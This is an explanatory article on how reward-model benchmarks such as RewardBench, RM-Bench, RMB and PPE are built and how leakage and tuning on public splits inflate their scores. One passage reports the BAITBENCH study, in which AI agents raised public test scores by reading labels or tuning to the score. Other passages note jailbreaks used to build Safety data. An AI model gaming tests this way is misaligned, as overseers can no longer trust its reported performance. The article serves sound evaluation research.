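# Reward-model benchmarks and test-set leakage: how RewardBench and similar tests are built, and how tuning on public splits inflates scores

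## What reward models and verifiers do, and how they are tested

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score for how good the answer is. Developers use these scores to train language models and to choose among a model's answers. A verifier judges only whether an answer, or one step in it, is correct. Researchers test both on benchmarks, which are collections of answers that people or programs have already labelled as better or worse, or as correct or incorrect. Most of these collections are free to download, so developers can let the test answers influence the model, on purpose or by accident. When that happens, the published benchmark score overstates how well the model will do on new answers.

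### Training on preference pairs

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people can usually tell which of two answers they prefer. Labellers read a prompt with two answers and mark one as chosen and the other as rejected, creating a preference pair. Developers then usually copy an existing language model, give it a final layer that outputs a single number, and train the copy on the pairs, as described in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark RewardBench.

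The training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write $r(x, y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

and the training loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the labeller's actual choice:

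$$\mathcal{L} = \log\left(1 + e^{\,r(x,\,y_{\text{rejected}}) - r(x,\,y_{\text{chosen}})}\right)$$

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and the reward model scores "Canberra" (chosen) at 2 and "Sydney" (rejected) at 1. The formula gives the labeller's choice a probability of $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, about 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the probability falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. If "Canberra" instead leads by three points, the loss is only 0.05, and further training on that pair changes the model little. Most of the change in training comes from pairs that the model ranks wrongly or only just ranks correctly.

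The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing, and a 2 from one reward model can't be compared with a 2 from another. When Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) compared the preferences of many reward models in *REWARDBENCH 2*, they therefore converted each model's scores into ranks first. For the same reason, benchmarks mostly ignore the size of the scores and test how a reward model orders the answers.

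### What the scores are for

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model, called the policy, answers many prompts and a reward model scores the answers. An algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Best-of-N sampling does not change the language model. The language model produces N answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user sees only the highest-scoring answer. If four answers score 0.3, 1.9, −0.4 and 1.2, the user sees the second.

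In both uses, the score stands in for a human judgement that it only approximates. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes the reward model as an imperfect proxy for human feedback, especially on material outside its training domain. Lambert and colleagues cite earlier work that found a strong correlation between an answer's length and its reward. Training a policy on such scores will tend to produce longer answers, whether or not the extra length is useful. A developer who knows about this fault can correct for it. But if an inflated benchmark score hides the fault, the language model will learn the reward model's errors, and the developer may discover them only after release.

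### Classifiers, implicit rewards, judges and verifiers

The design described so far is a classifier with a scalar output, meaning a single number. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without one and trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves. One can still read a reward off the finished policy $\pi$ by comparing it with the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ from which the training started:

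$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Here $\beta$ is a constant from the training and $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. The comparison then depends on how much the training raised or lowered each answer's probability. If it quadrupled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one, the log ratios are 1.39 and −0.69, and the chosen answer wins even if the rejected one is still the likelier text. The calculation needs the reference model, which developers do not always publish. The accuracy of such implicit rewards can also vary widely between test sets. Lambert and colleagues found that Tülu 2, a DPO model with 70 billion parameters, picked the chosen answer in 97.5% of the ordinary chat pairs but averaged 52.8% on older preference test sets,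 where random guessing would score 50%.

A language model can also act as a judge, reading a prompt and two answers, then writing a critique followed by a verdict. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) splits the probability of this output into the probability of the critique and the probability of the verdict given the critique, and notes that the usual training supervises only the verdict. The paper considers this a mistake because such training assumes that correct outcomes will lead to sound reasons. With only two answers to choose from, a judge whose critique is worthless can still reach the right verdict half the time by guessing.

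Verifiers check whether an answer is correct, and some are ordinary programs. For example, a few lines of code can check whether an answer avoids the letter u. When no program can do the check, developers train a model. An outcome verifier estimates whether the answer as a whole is correct, usually from its final result, while a process verifier judges each step. If a pupil reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the two sixes, a sound outcome verifier would accept the answer because the result is right, but a sound process verifier would reject the step. Developers also have to set a threshold to turn a score into a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect", which is another choice that a test set can influence.

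### Accuracy and its chance level

The standard measure for preference pairs is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen answer higher. Random guessing gives 50%. Malik and colleagues use a harder format for most of their benchmark, with one correct and three incorrect answers per prompt. The reward model gets a point only if it scores the correct answer highest, so guessing gives 25%. This measure is best-of-N accuracy with N equal to 4. It resembles best-of-N sampling, except that the labels are known in advance and the purpose is to grade the reward model.

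Pairwise accuracy does not determine best-of-4 accuracy. Take a reward model that ranks the correct answer above each of three incorrect ones 90% of the time. It picks the correct answer out of four on 90% of prompts if its mistakes all fall on the same prompts, but on only 70% if they all fall on different prompts. A lower score on a best-of-4 benchmark than on a pairwise one is therefore not evidence of leakage by itself.

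Judges that rate each answer from 1 to 10 often give several answers the same rating, which complicates scoring. Malik and colleagues award half a point when the correct answer ties with one other for first place, a third of a point for a three-way tie and a quarter when all four answers tie. A judge that rates every answer a 7 therefore scores at chance.

The highest accuracy a reward model can reach also depends on the test set. On older sets that record human labellers' preferences, Lambert and colleagues put this ceiling at between 60% and 70%, because the labellers disagree with one another. Lambert and colleagues expect a good reward model to be right every time on pairs where the rejected answer has a verifiable fault, such as a bug or a false statement.

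### What the training, development and test splits are for

A reward model with millions of adjustable parameters can memorise its training pairs, so its accuracy on them is a poor guide to its accuracy on new ones. Researchers therefore divide their data into training, development and test splits. They fit the model on the training split and use the development split to choose how long to train, which base model to start from, how to word a judge's prompt and where to set a verifier's threshold. Once all these choices are final, they measure the result on the test split.

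Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models for their study, varying the learning rate, the number of passes over the data, the base model and the training data. Choosing the best model from such a set requires labelled data, and those data cannot then serve as an impartial test of the chosen model.

If a finished model scores 80% on 500 test pairs, the standard 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy extends about 3.5 percentage points either side of that score. This calculation assumes that nobody used those pairs to train or select the model. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) observes that researchers rarely use a held-out set only once, and often try many models on it and report only the best. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes the result as a closed feedback loop between practitioner and test set. Hardt's *Climbing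 a shaky ladder* (2017) explains that the usual confidence bounds no longer hold because the model is not independent of the held-out data.

Researchers have never followed the rule closely. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* recalls that statisticians wanted test sets locked in a vault, but machine-learning researchers put them on the internet. The essay says this worked better than it should have, since rankings of image classifiers largely held up on new datasets, although the accuracy figures did not. It expresses less confidence about language models, because they train on large crawls of the web and outsiders cannot know what data a given model was trained on.

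Once the labels are public, calling a split "test" does not stop developers from tuning on it. If a developer consults the test file every week, it is effectively a development split. Separate files can also contain similar items, and *Position* (2025), a paper that holds up AI competitions as the standard for evaluation, argues for a stricter rule that no test item should be too similar to any training item.

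### How test information leaks

Leakage is any route by which information about the test items influences the system being tested. A hypothetical benchmark of 500 pairs of computer programs can illustrate the main routes. In one pair, both programs respond to a request for a function that returns the median of a list. The chosen program is correct, and the rejected one fails when the list has an even number of entries.

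Suppose first that a developer gathers training data from the web, and the data includes a copy of the median pair. Training then raises the correct program's score above the faulty one's. The reward model ranks the pair correctly on the test, but it may be unable to find the same bug in a new program. This is contamination, and close copies or paraphrases of the pair can have the same effect.

A developer can also inflate a reward model's test score without training on any test items. Suppose she trains forty versions of the model, runs each on the 500 test pairs, and publishes the one with the highest score. Some versions rank some pairs correctly by luck, and the highest scorer probably had more luck than most. That luck does not carry over to new pairs. This is called adaptive overfitting.

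Finally, a reward model can score well by exploiting patterns in how the benchmark was made. Suppose the benchmark's builders took the correct programs from human programmers and the faulty ones from a language model. (RewardBench's mathematics pairs are built this way, with human reference answers and incorrect model answers.) A reward model trained on data made the same way can learn to prefer code that looks human-written. It can then rank the median pair correctly by style, without finding the bug.

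Malik and colleagues found evidence that reward models respond to the source of a text. They collected answers from eight language models to 977 prompts and compared how reward models built on different base models ranked them. Reward models built on Tulu models ranked Tulu's answers higher than other reward models did, and the Llama and Qwen families showed the same pattern. The preference was slight but statistically significant, and it persisted when the researchers separated the reward models by training data. If a benchmark took all its chosen answers from one family, reward models built on that family would score higher without being better judges of quality. I would call this advantage leakage only if the developer used knowledge of how the benchmark was built to choose the base model or training data, since a developer may have picked the base model without considering the benchmark.

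*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) uses small artificial tasks in which score inflation can be measured. It tests AI agents that fit models to tables of numbers, so its results apply to reward models only by analogy. In one task every label is a coin flip, so no honest method can reliably beat 50%, but the agents could raise their score on a public test set by reading its labels or by repeatedly adjusting their predictions in response to the score. Among the runs on this task that the study's judges classed as cheating, median accuracy on the public set was 25 percentage points above that on a hidden set. For the other runs the gap was half a point. The judges had seen the hidden scores, so the contrast partly reflects how they sorted the runs, but it still shows how much a public score can be inflated when the data contain nothing to learn.

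### When a clean test predicts little

A benchmark free of leakage can still be a poor predictor of how well reward models work in practice. Malik and colleagues took about 70% of their prompts from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots, and then compared benchmark scores with performance in best-of-N sampling. Across 113 reward models, each choosing among 16 answers per prompt, the correlation between benchmark score and results on seven other evaluations was 0.87.

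The results were different for reinforcement learning. The researchers trained one policy with each of 17 reward models, starting from a language model that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality, close to the 60.3 of a comparable model trained with DPO. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly because they came from a different base model than the policy. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy on such a benchmark is necessary but not sufficient for good RLHF training. The scores were sound measurements of accuracy, but the outcome of training also depended on the match between reward model and policy. This is not leakage, and keeping the test answers secret would not have changed the results.

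## How benchmarks of preference pairs are built

To build a benchmark of preference pairs, researchers need prompts, at least two answers to each prompt, and a basis for judging one answer better. They can write this material themselves, collect it from people who use chatbots, or take it from older datasets. RewardBench draws mostly on older datasets. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) launched it in March 2024 with the data, code and a leaderboard online. The launch post, Ai2's *RewardBench* (2024), describes the answers as "strategically sampled or hand-selected" from a range of models.

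### Inside RewardBench

RewardBench has 2,985 pairs in four sections. Lambert and colleagues wanted the preferred answer in each pair to be better for a reason that people could check.

| Section | Pairs | Source of prompts | Why the rejected answer is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | AlpacaEval, MT-Bench | A weaker model wrote it, or it has a much lower rating |
| Chat Hard | 456 | MT-Bench, LLMBar | It has a slightly lower rating, or it answers a different request |
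| Safety | 740 | XSTest, Do-Not-Answer, Ai2's own refusal prompts | It helps with a harmful request, or refuses a harmless one |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | HumanEvalPack, PRM800K | The code has a bug, or the mathematics is wrong |

The Chat section of RewardBench takes its prompts from AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, two sets of open-ended prompts for comparing chatbots, and mostly pairs answers from models of very different strength. In 100 pairs, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen answer and Alpaca 7B, a small early chatbot, wrote the rejected one. Another 190 pair Llama 2 Chat 70B with Guanaco 13B, or Tülu 2 DPO 70B with an older OpenAI model. The other 68 use existing ratings, for example pairing an answer rated 10 with one rated 1. FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, a reward model from 2024, scored 99.4% on the Chat section, missing only about two of the 358 pairs. When scores are this high, the section can hardly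 distinguish one good reward model from another.

Chat Hard relies mainly on LLMBar, a dataset designed to mislead language models acting as judges. In 226 of its pairs, the rejected answer responds to a similar but different prompt, so it can be fluent and well organised without answering the question. GPT-4 wrote a deliberately unhelpful answer for 47 more pairs, and people built another 46 by hand. Starling-RM-34B picked the chosen answer in 91.0% of LLMBar's ordinary pairs but in only 31.3% of the largest group of similar-prompt pairs. The second figure is well below chance, so something about the off-topic answers must have raised their scores.

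The Safety section has 490 pairs with dangerous requests, which the model should refuse, and 250 with harmless requests that contain alarming words, which it should answer. The harmless requests come from XSTest, a set of prompts for detecting needless refusals. A reward model that always preferred the refusal would therefore get 66% of the section right, and one that never did would get 34%. Real models come close to both extremes. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat preferred the refusal on 93.0% of the dangerous requests but the helpful answer on only 41.6% of the harmless ones, while UltraRM-13b scored 18.0% and 94.8%.

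Nearly half of the Reasoning section's weight comes from code pairs whose bugs are hard to see, because the chosen and rejected programs often differ by only one or two tokens (words or pieces of words). The 984 code pairs come from HumanEvalPack, which poses the same 164 programming problems in six languages. A reward model trained on data that includes the Python solutions may therefore have an advantage on the Java and Rust versions too. The section's other 447 pairs are the mathematics pairs described earlier, which pair a human reference answer with a language model's incorrect one.

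### From pairs to a single score

Within Chat, Chat Hard and Safety, every pair counts equally. Reasoning has 984 code pairs and 447 mathematics pairs, so Lambert and colleagues gave each mathematics pair about 2.2 times the weight of a code pair to make the two subjects count equally. A reward model with 95% on code and 65% on mathematics therefore scores 80.0 for the section, whereas a plain average over pairs would give 85.6.

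The original score also includes a fifth section, called Prior Sets, with about 17,200 pairs from the test sets of earlier preference datasets. These include 9,000 comparisons of summaries from OpenAI and 6,192 comparisons of helpfulness from Anthropic. Lambert and colleagues averaged the four sets in this section without regard to size and gave the result half the weight of the other sections, citing noise and the lack of clearly defined tasks. The score of ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1, the best open reward model in their paper, works out as follows:

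$$\frac{96.9 + 76.8 + 92.2 + 97.3 + 0.5 \times 74.3}{4.5} = 89.0$$

Without Prior Sets, the same model averages 90.8. Excluding Prior Sets can also change the ranking. With them, RM-Mistral-7B, a classifier, scores 79.3 and StableLM 2 12B Chat scores 77.4. Without them, StableLM leads by 81.0 to 79.8, because its 48.4% on the older sets no longer lowers its average. The published table mixes the two methods, since two Prometheus judges have no result on Prior Sets and their overall scores match the average of the other four sections.

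Later papers often report only those four. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for example, lists Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning, plus an average. The same reward model can score 89.0 in one paper and 90.8 in another, and a reader could easily mistake the difference for progress.

There was a case for dropping Prior Sets, because some models that did well on them, including UltraRM-13b and PairRM, had trained on the training splits of the same datasets. This is legitimate, and the Starling reward models did well without it, but training on prompts and labels from the same sources as a test split can raise a model's score on it.

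The averaging also gives some pairs far more influence than others. One Chat Hard pair moves the overall score by about 0.05 points, and one code pair moves it by about 0.01. Suppose a reward model's training data contained 46 Chat Hard pairs (1.5% of the benchmark) that the model would otherwise get wrong. If it memorised them all, its Chat Hard score would rise by 10 points and its overall score by 2.2. In the 2024 table, that increase would have lifted the third-ranked model past the second.

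### RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues released a successor in June 2025, when the best reward models had little left to gain on the first version. They started with about 3,000 prompts and kept 1,865. (Some text in an earlier version of the paper gives 1,876, but the later version's text and table both give 1,865, and *Beyond Rubrics* gives the same number.) The team checked the prompts for overlap with twenty widely used evaluations of language models. Twenty models supplied answers. In every domain except Ties, each prompt has four answers, one of which is right.

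The prompts fall into six domains, and the researchers labelled the answers differently in each.

In **Factuality** (475 prompts), some wrong answers contain errors that models made on their own, while others come from models told to include subtle mistakes. GPT-4o sorted the answers into accurate and inaccurate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate answer from each set of four. The researchers discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed, and people checked only samples.

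**Precise Instruction Following** (160) adds a condition to the prompt, such as ending every sentence with an emoji, and a program checks whether the answer meets it. All four answers to a prompt come from the same language model, because otherwise a clumsy answer that met the condition might be compared with an excellent one that missed it, and neither would be clearly better. The researchers also dropped the strictest conditions, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet, because meeting them ruined the answers.

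For **Math** (183 items), several models each answered every prompt five times, and the most common result became the reference. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct then compared each answer with this reference. Malik and colleagues considered this comparison too unreliable to use alone, so people verified every item.

**Safety** (450) pairs one refusal, full or partial, with three answers that comply. GPT-4o graded the answers against written rules, and people checked every item. Most newer models refused the harmful requests, so the team got compliant answers from older models, deliberately permissive models, and simple jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training).

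For **Focus** (495 items), a language model slightly altered each prompt, and answers to the altered prompts were used as wrong answers to the original. For a prompt that asks for the arguments for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, the rejected answers discuss the environmental damage or the shift in public opinion. The researchers checked that this method worked but did not check each item.

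**Ties** (102) consists of questions with several right answers, which the researchers wrote by hand with help from AI models. "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven. A reward model should score all of them above any wrong answer, and should not care much whether the answer is red or green. The score combines two tests. Let $C$ be the right answers and $W$ the wrong ones. The first test requires

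$$\min_{y \in C} r(y) > \max_{y \in W} r(y)$$

and the second asks for a gap between right and wrong that is wider than the spread among the right answers:

$$\min_{y \in C} r(y) - \max_{y \in W} r(y) > \max_{y \in C} r(y) - \min_{y \in C} r(y)$$

A reward model that scores red 2.1, green 1.8, violet 1.7 and brown 0.9 passes both tests, because the lowest right answer beats brown by 0.8, which is more than the 0.4 spread among the right answers. If red rises to 5.0, the spread grows to 3.3 and the model fails the second test. Training a language model on those scores would push it toward "red" more strongly than away from "brown". Pairwise accuracy cannot detect this fault, because every right answer still beats brown.

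The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores. In the paper's later version, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B leads with 84.1. Models generally score about 20 points lower than on the first RewardBench. The leading model's domain scores range from 98.4% on Focus to 66.3% on Precise Instruction Following. The latter domain has only 160 prompts, so the 95% confidence interval for that score is about 7 points either side.

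### Style, scenarios and real votes

Other groups tried to fix particular faults in the first RewardBench. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, objected to pairing a strong model's answer with a weak model's, because a reward model can learn to recognise the strong model's style without assessing the content. GPT-4o wrote both answers in most of their pairs. For chat, they had it insert factual errors into its own correct answers. For code and mathematics, they sampled several answers to each prompt and kept one correct and one incorrect answer, using unit tests to check code and reference results to check mathematics.

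RM-Bench includes three versions of every answer: short, long, and long with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. Comparing each version of the right answer with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. Normal accuracy is the average over the three comparisons in which both answers have the same style. Easy accuracy covers the three in which the right answer has the more elaborate style, and hard accuracy covers the three in which the wrong answer does. A reward model that simply preferred long, formatted text would get 100% on the easy comparisons, 0% on the hard ones and about 50% on the rest, so its overall average would be about 50%, the same as random guessing.

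RM-Bench gives an example about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment about quantum superposition. One reward model scored a correct one-sentence answer 4.48, the same sentence with "entanglement" wrongly replacing "superposition" 4.47, and a longer wrong answer 4.66. Across the benchmark, leading reward models fell to 46.6% on the hard comparisons, slightly worse than guessing. The paper's item counts are less reliable than its design. The text lists 183 chat items but the table lists 129, and the 529 mathematics items outnumber the 447 prompts they supposedly came from.

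For variety, *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses about 3,200 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, sorted into 37 scenarios for helpfulness and 12 for harmlessness. Fourteen language models answered the prompts. For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo listed five features that a good answer should have, then rated every answer on a five-point scale. The researchers paired answers with different ratings, leaving out pairs rated 2.5 or more points apart as too easy, and obtained more than 18,000 pairs. They also made lists in which a model must prefer one better answer to each of at least two worse ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose correctly in 83.8% of the helpfulness pairs but in only 70.5% of the lists.

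Labels written by GPT-4 Turbo may favour other models from the same company, but RMB's results give only weak evidence of this. GPT-4o came first overall, but it scored below Claude 3.5 Sonnet on helpfulness in both formats.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which has one part based on human preferences and another on answers with known correctness. The preference part contains 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. The researchers sampled 50,000 of these comparisons so that 20 well-known models appeared about equally often, removed duplicates, personal information and harmful conversations, and took a random subset of the rest. The votes come from 6,120 people, and the prompts are in more than 121 languages.

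PPE measures pairwise accuracy on these votes, excluding ties. It also combines each reward model's judgments into a ranking of the 20 language models and compares that with the ranking from the human votes. A reward model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Random mistakes on individual votes largely cancel out in the ranking, whereas a small but steady bias towards one company's models will push those models up the list.

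| Benchmark | Prompts | Answers | Labels | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Mostly existing test sets | Models and people | Ratings, known faults, human checks | Pairs |
| RewardBench 2 | About 70% unreleased user prompts | 20 models and some human text | Programs, model judges, human checks | One right answer in four, plus Ties |
| RM-Bench | Existing test sets | Mostly GPT-4o | Unit tests, reference results, human checks | Nine style comparisons per prompt |
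| RMB | Public user prompts | 14 models | GPT-4 Turbo ratings | Pairs and lists |
| PPE, preference part | Chatbot Arena users | 20 models | Votes by 6,120 people | Pairs |

### Which choices invite leakage

Reusing prompts saves work, but the prompts may have been online for years before the benchmark appears, so they can be in a base model's training data before anyone starts to build a reward model from it. Reuse also links benchmarks that look independent. According to Malik and colleagues, RewardBench shares its prompt pool with RM-Bench, ReWordBench (which adds typos and paraphrases) and M-RewardBench (which tests other languages). Training a reward model on that pool might raise its scores on all four, so agreement between them would be poor evidence that the model had become better. RMB's WildChat prompts were also public, although its ratings were new.

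New prompts protect a benchmark only until its builders publish the right answers. After that, developers can use the score to guide changes to their models, which turns the benchmark into a development set. In its launch post for the first RewardBench, Ai2 encouraged researchers to let the leaderboard "inform their experimental design decisions". Malik and colleagues likewise welcomed RewardBench 2's low chance level because it leaves "headroom for hillclimbing", which means making repeated changes to raise the score.

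Malik and colleagues suspect that this had already happened to the first RewardBench. When they compared scores on the two versions, the scores followed a tighter pattern for reward models they had trained than for models from elsewhere. Outside developers had a reason to tune for the old benchmark, which would raise their old scores without raising the new ones. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the team's own models shared a training method and a small set of base models and datasets. Models that similar would probably follow a tighter pattern even if nobody had tuned for the benchmark.

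The number of models used to write a benchmark's answers, another common worry, matters less than whether knowing which model wrote an answer reveals its label. The Chat section of RewardBench has answers from a variety of models, but in 100 of its pairs the preferred answer is always from GPT-4 Turbo and the rejected one from Alpaca. A single model wrote most of the answers in RM-Bench, so authorship doesn't reveal their labels. But for its 284 harmful requests, GPT-4o wrote every refusal and an uncensored version of Llama wrote every harmful answer, so a reward model could get these right by telling the two models apart.

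The same problem can arise when one model writes both answers, if its deliberate mistakes differ from its natural ones. Malik and colleagues tried building Factuality with only natural errors, only induced errors, and a mixture. Natural errors were the hardest for reward models to spot, which suggests that the instruction to make a mistake leaves traces in the answer. They used the mixture because natural errors alone gave too few items. Reward models ranked similarly regardless of the choice, with correlations above 0.85, so it probably affected the scores more than the ranking.

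PPE has an advantage over the other benchmarks because, as Frick and colleagues point out, they can collect new votes at any time and replace a set that has leaked. A fresh set would mostly stop memorised answers from helping. But it would also contain answers from newer language models, so if scores fell, it would take some work to tell whether the old scores had been inflated or the new pairs were harder.

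Neither version of RewardBench sets aside pairs for development, so researchers who need them make their own splits. *Beyond Rubrics* takes 100 prompts from each of RewardBench 2's domains except Ties for tuning and tests on the remaining 1,263. Only 60 of those are for Precise Instruction Following, which gives an accuracy near 50% a margin of error of about 13 points either way. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) trains on the first 130 pairs of each RewardBench category. If the file follows the order of the table in the RewardBench paper, the first 130 Chat pairs would include all 100 that compare GPT-4 Turbo with Alpaca, and the remaining test pairs would be harder than the full category. Results from such splits are not comparable with the leaderboard. The tuning and test pairs also share sources and methods, so a system can learn patterns in how the benchmark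 was built that raise its test score.

### Wrong labels and honest disagreement

Even without leakage, a score can mean only as much as the labels behind it. Suppose a fraction $e$ of the labels in a set of pairs is wrong, and a reward model picks the truly better answer with probability $a$, whether or not the label is right. Its measured accuracy will be

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

If 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect reward model scores 95%, one that is right 90% of the time scores 86%, and one that is right 80% of the time scores 77%. The measured gap between the last two is 9 points instead of 10. If 25% of the labels are wrong, that gap shrinks to 5 points, and detecting it takes many more items.

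A score above $1-e$ is therefore suspect, because the reward model must be agreeing with some wrong labels. It may have memorised them, or it may share a bias with the labeller, as could happen when a reward model trained on GPT-4's preferences is tested on pairs that GPT-4 labelled.

Applying this to a real benchmark requires knowing $e$, which is hard to determine. Zhou and colleagues had three people judge a random sample of 200 pairs and compared their choices with the labels. On helpfulness, people agreed with RMB's labels 75.4% of the time and with RewardBench's 74.8%, falling to 72.4% for Chat Hard. On harmlessness, they agreed with RMB's labels 78.0% of the time and with RewardBench's 89.1%. Zhou and colleagues attribute RewardBench's higher harmlessness figure to its simpler task, which is only to judge whether an answer refuses, while RMB also compares two harmless answers.

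ArmoRM agrees with 96.9% of RewardBench's Chat labels. The study shows that ordinary readers would not have produced the same labels, so a difference of a few points near the top of the Chat table is weak evidence of what people prefer. It does not show that a quarter of the labels are wrong or that ArmoRM has memorised them. People overlook things, especially in Chat Hard, where many of the rejected answers come from LLMBar and were designed to look good. Some pairs may have no clear winner, and a figure of 75% from only 200 pairs is uncertain by about 6 points either way.

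RewardBench 2's Factuality labels raise a similar doubt. An item could enter the set only if Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with GPT-4o about it. Yet when Malik and colleagues later tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a judge on this domain, it scored 73.3%, more than 25 points below what its verdicts during filtering would have earned. The gap may arise partly because the filter asked specifically about accuracy, while the judge had to choose or rate the best answer, and partly because language models do not always repeat their verdicts. Agreement from a second language model is therefore a weaker check than it sounds, and it cannot catch an error that both models make.

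Better checking will not help when people disagree because their tastes differ. Malik and colleagues tried to avoid such cases in Safety by leaving out contested categories, including requests on subjective matters and requests that treat the chatbot as a person. PPE includes such cases, with the aim of averaging over the disagreement. Its 6,120 voters contributed fewer than three votes each on average, so no single person's taste can dominate, although each label is only one visitor's opinion.

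Disagreement among voters keeps scores on PPE's human votes low and close together. Malik and colleagues ran 14 of their better reward models on several benchmarks, and scores ranged from 76.2% to 89.3% on RewardBench but only from 59.5% to 63.5% on these votes. PPE has about 16,000 votes, so sampling error is below one point either way before ties are removed, and the scores can still distinguish the best of these models from the worst. The low scores don't mean the reward models are bad, since disagreement sets a similar ceiling on the older preference sets. If a reward model scored 90% on such votes, that would be a reason to search its training data for them.

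## How benchmarks of correct and incorrect answers are built

When a question has an objectively correct answer, researchers can label a language model's answers as correct or incorrect without collecting votes. They compare the final result with a reference answer, run the model's code against unit tests (inputs whose correct outputs are known), or have an expert check each step.

Most benchmarks of this kind start with questions from an existing test. A language model answers each question several times, and a program grades the answers. Researchers discard questions whose answers all got the same grade, then either pair a correct answer with an incorrect one or keep single answers with their grades. Pairs suit reward models and judges, but single answers are a better test of a verifier, because a pair always contains a correct answer and a verifier may have to reject every answer it is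 given.

### Thirty-two answers to each question

The correctness part of PPE takes its questions from five public tests: MMLU-Pro (college-level multiple choice), MATH (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science), MBPP Plus (short programs) and IFEval (instructions that a program can check were followed). Frick and colleagues randomly drew up to 500 questions from each test and had each of four models (Llama 3 8B Instruct, Gemma 2 9B, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini) answer every question 32 times. They graded the answers with each test's own checking program.

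With a few exceptions, PPE keeps a question only if between 10% and 90% of the model's 32 answers were correct, which means 4 to 28 answers. It then samples up to 128 of the remaining questions per model and test, giving 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each, or 81,760 answers. Some prompts contain the same question. Each test supplies more than 500 prompts, so any test with fewer than 500 questions must repeat some, with answers from different models. Anyone who divides PPE into development and test data should therefore split it by question.

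The lower limit is meant to remove answers that are right by luck, such as a correct letter after nonsensical reasoning, but it can remove only some of them. A model that guesses among ten options will get at least four of 32 answers right about 40% of the time, and on GPQA, which has four options, it will average eight. A reward model can't identify a lucky answer as correct from its reasoning, which may be one reason GPQA scores are low. The best judge in the paper picked the correct answer in 63% of GPQA pairs, and most judges and reward models scored between 53% and 59%.

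All 32 answers to a prompt come from one language model, so a reward model can't improve its score by recognising which model wrote an answer, but it can still use length. Frick and colleagues included a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which always prefers the longer answer, and it scored 31% on MBPP Plus. Preferring the shorter program would therefore have scored about 69%, ignoring ties. Only one reward model in the table, Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, did better, with 74%. A good score on MBPP Plus may partly reflect a preference for short code.

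To measure pairwise accuracy, the researchers drew five pairs from each set of 32 answers, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. They also plotted best-of-K curves, which show how often a reward model picks a correct answer from K randomly drawn ones, for K from 1 to 32. If 8 of the 32 answers are correct, a perfect reward model picks a correct one 25% of the time at K = 1, about 70% at K = 4, and always at K = 32. A flawed one may get worse as K grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include a wrong answer that it overrates. Frick and colleagues found this decline with many reward models on MBPP Plus. Pairwise accuracy can miss the problem, since one overrated answer appears in few of the pairs.

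### Pairs that GPT-4o finds hard

In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) reasoned that a model that answers a question correctly only some of the time will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. For the knowledge part of the benchmark, they took 100 MMLU-Pro questions from each of 14 disciplines and collected five answers to each question from GPT-4o. Only 347 of the 1,400 questions received both correct and incorrect answers. From these, they kept 11 pairs per discipline, 154 in all, each with one correct and one incorrect answer.

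JudgeBench has another 98 reasoning pairs and 56 mathematics pairs based on LiveBench questions, and 42 coding pairs based on LiveCodeBench, bringing the total to 350. (An appendix gives 46 mathematics pairs, but only 56 fits the total.) Correct answers average 562 tokens and incorrect ones 561, so length should help much less in identifying the correct answer than it does on PPE's programs. LiveBench releases new questions every month to keep them out of training data, but the ones in JudgeBench have been public since 2024. Researchers still use JudgeBench, for example in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), which also tests on PPE.

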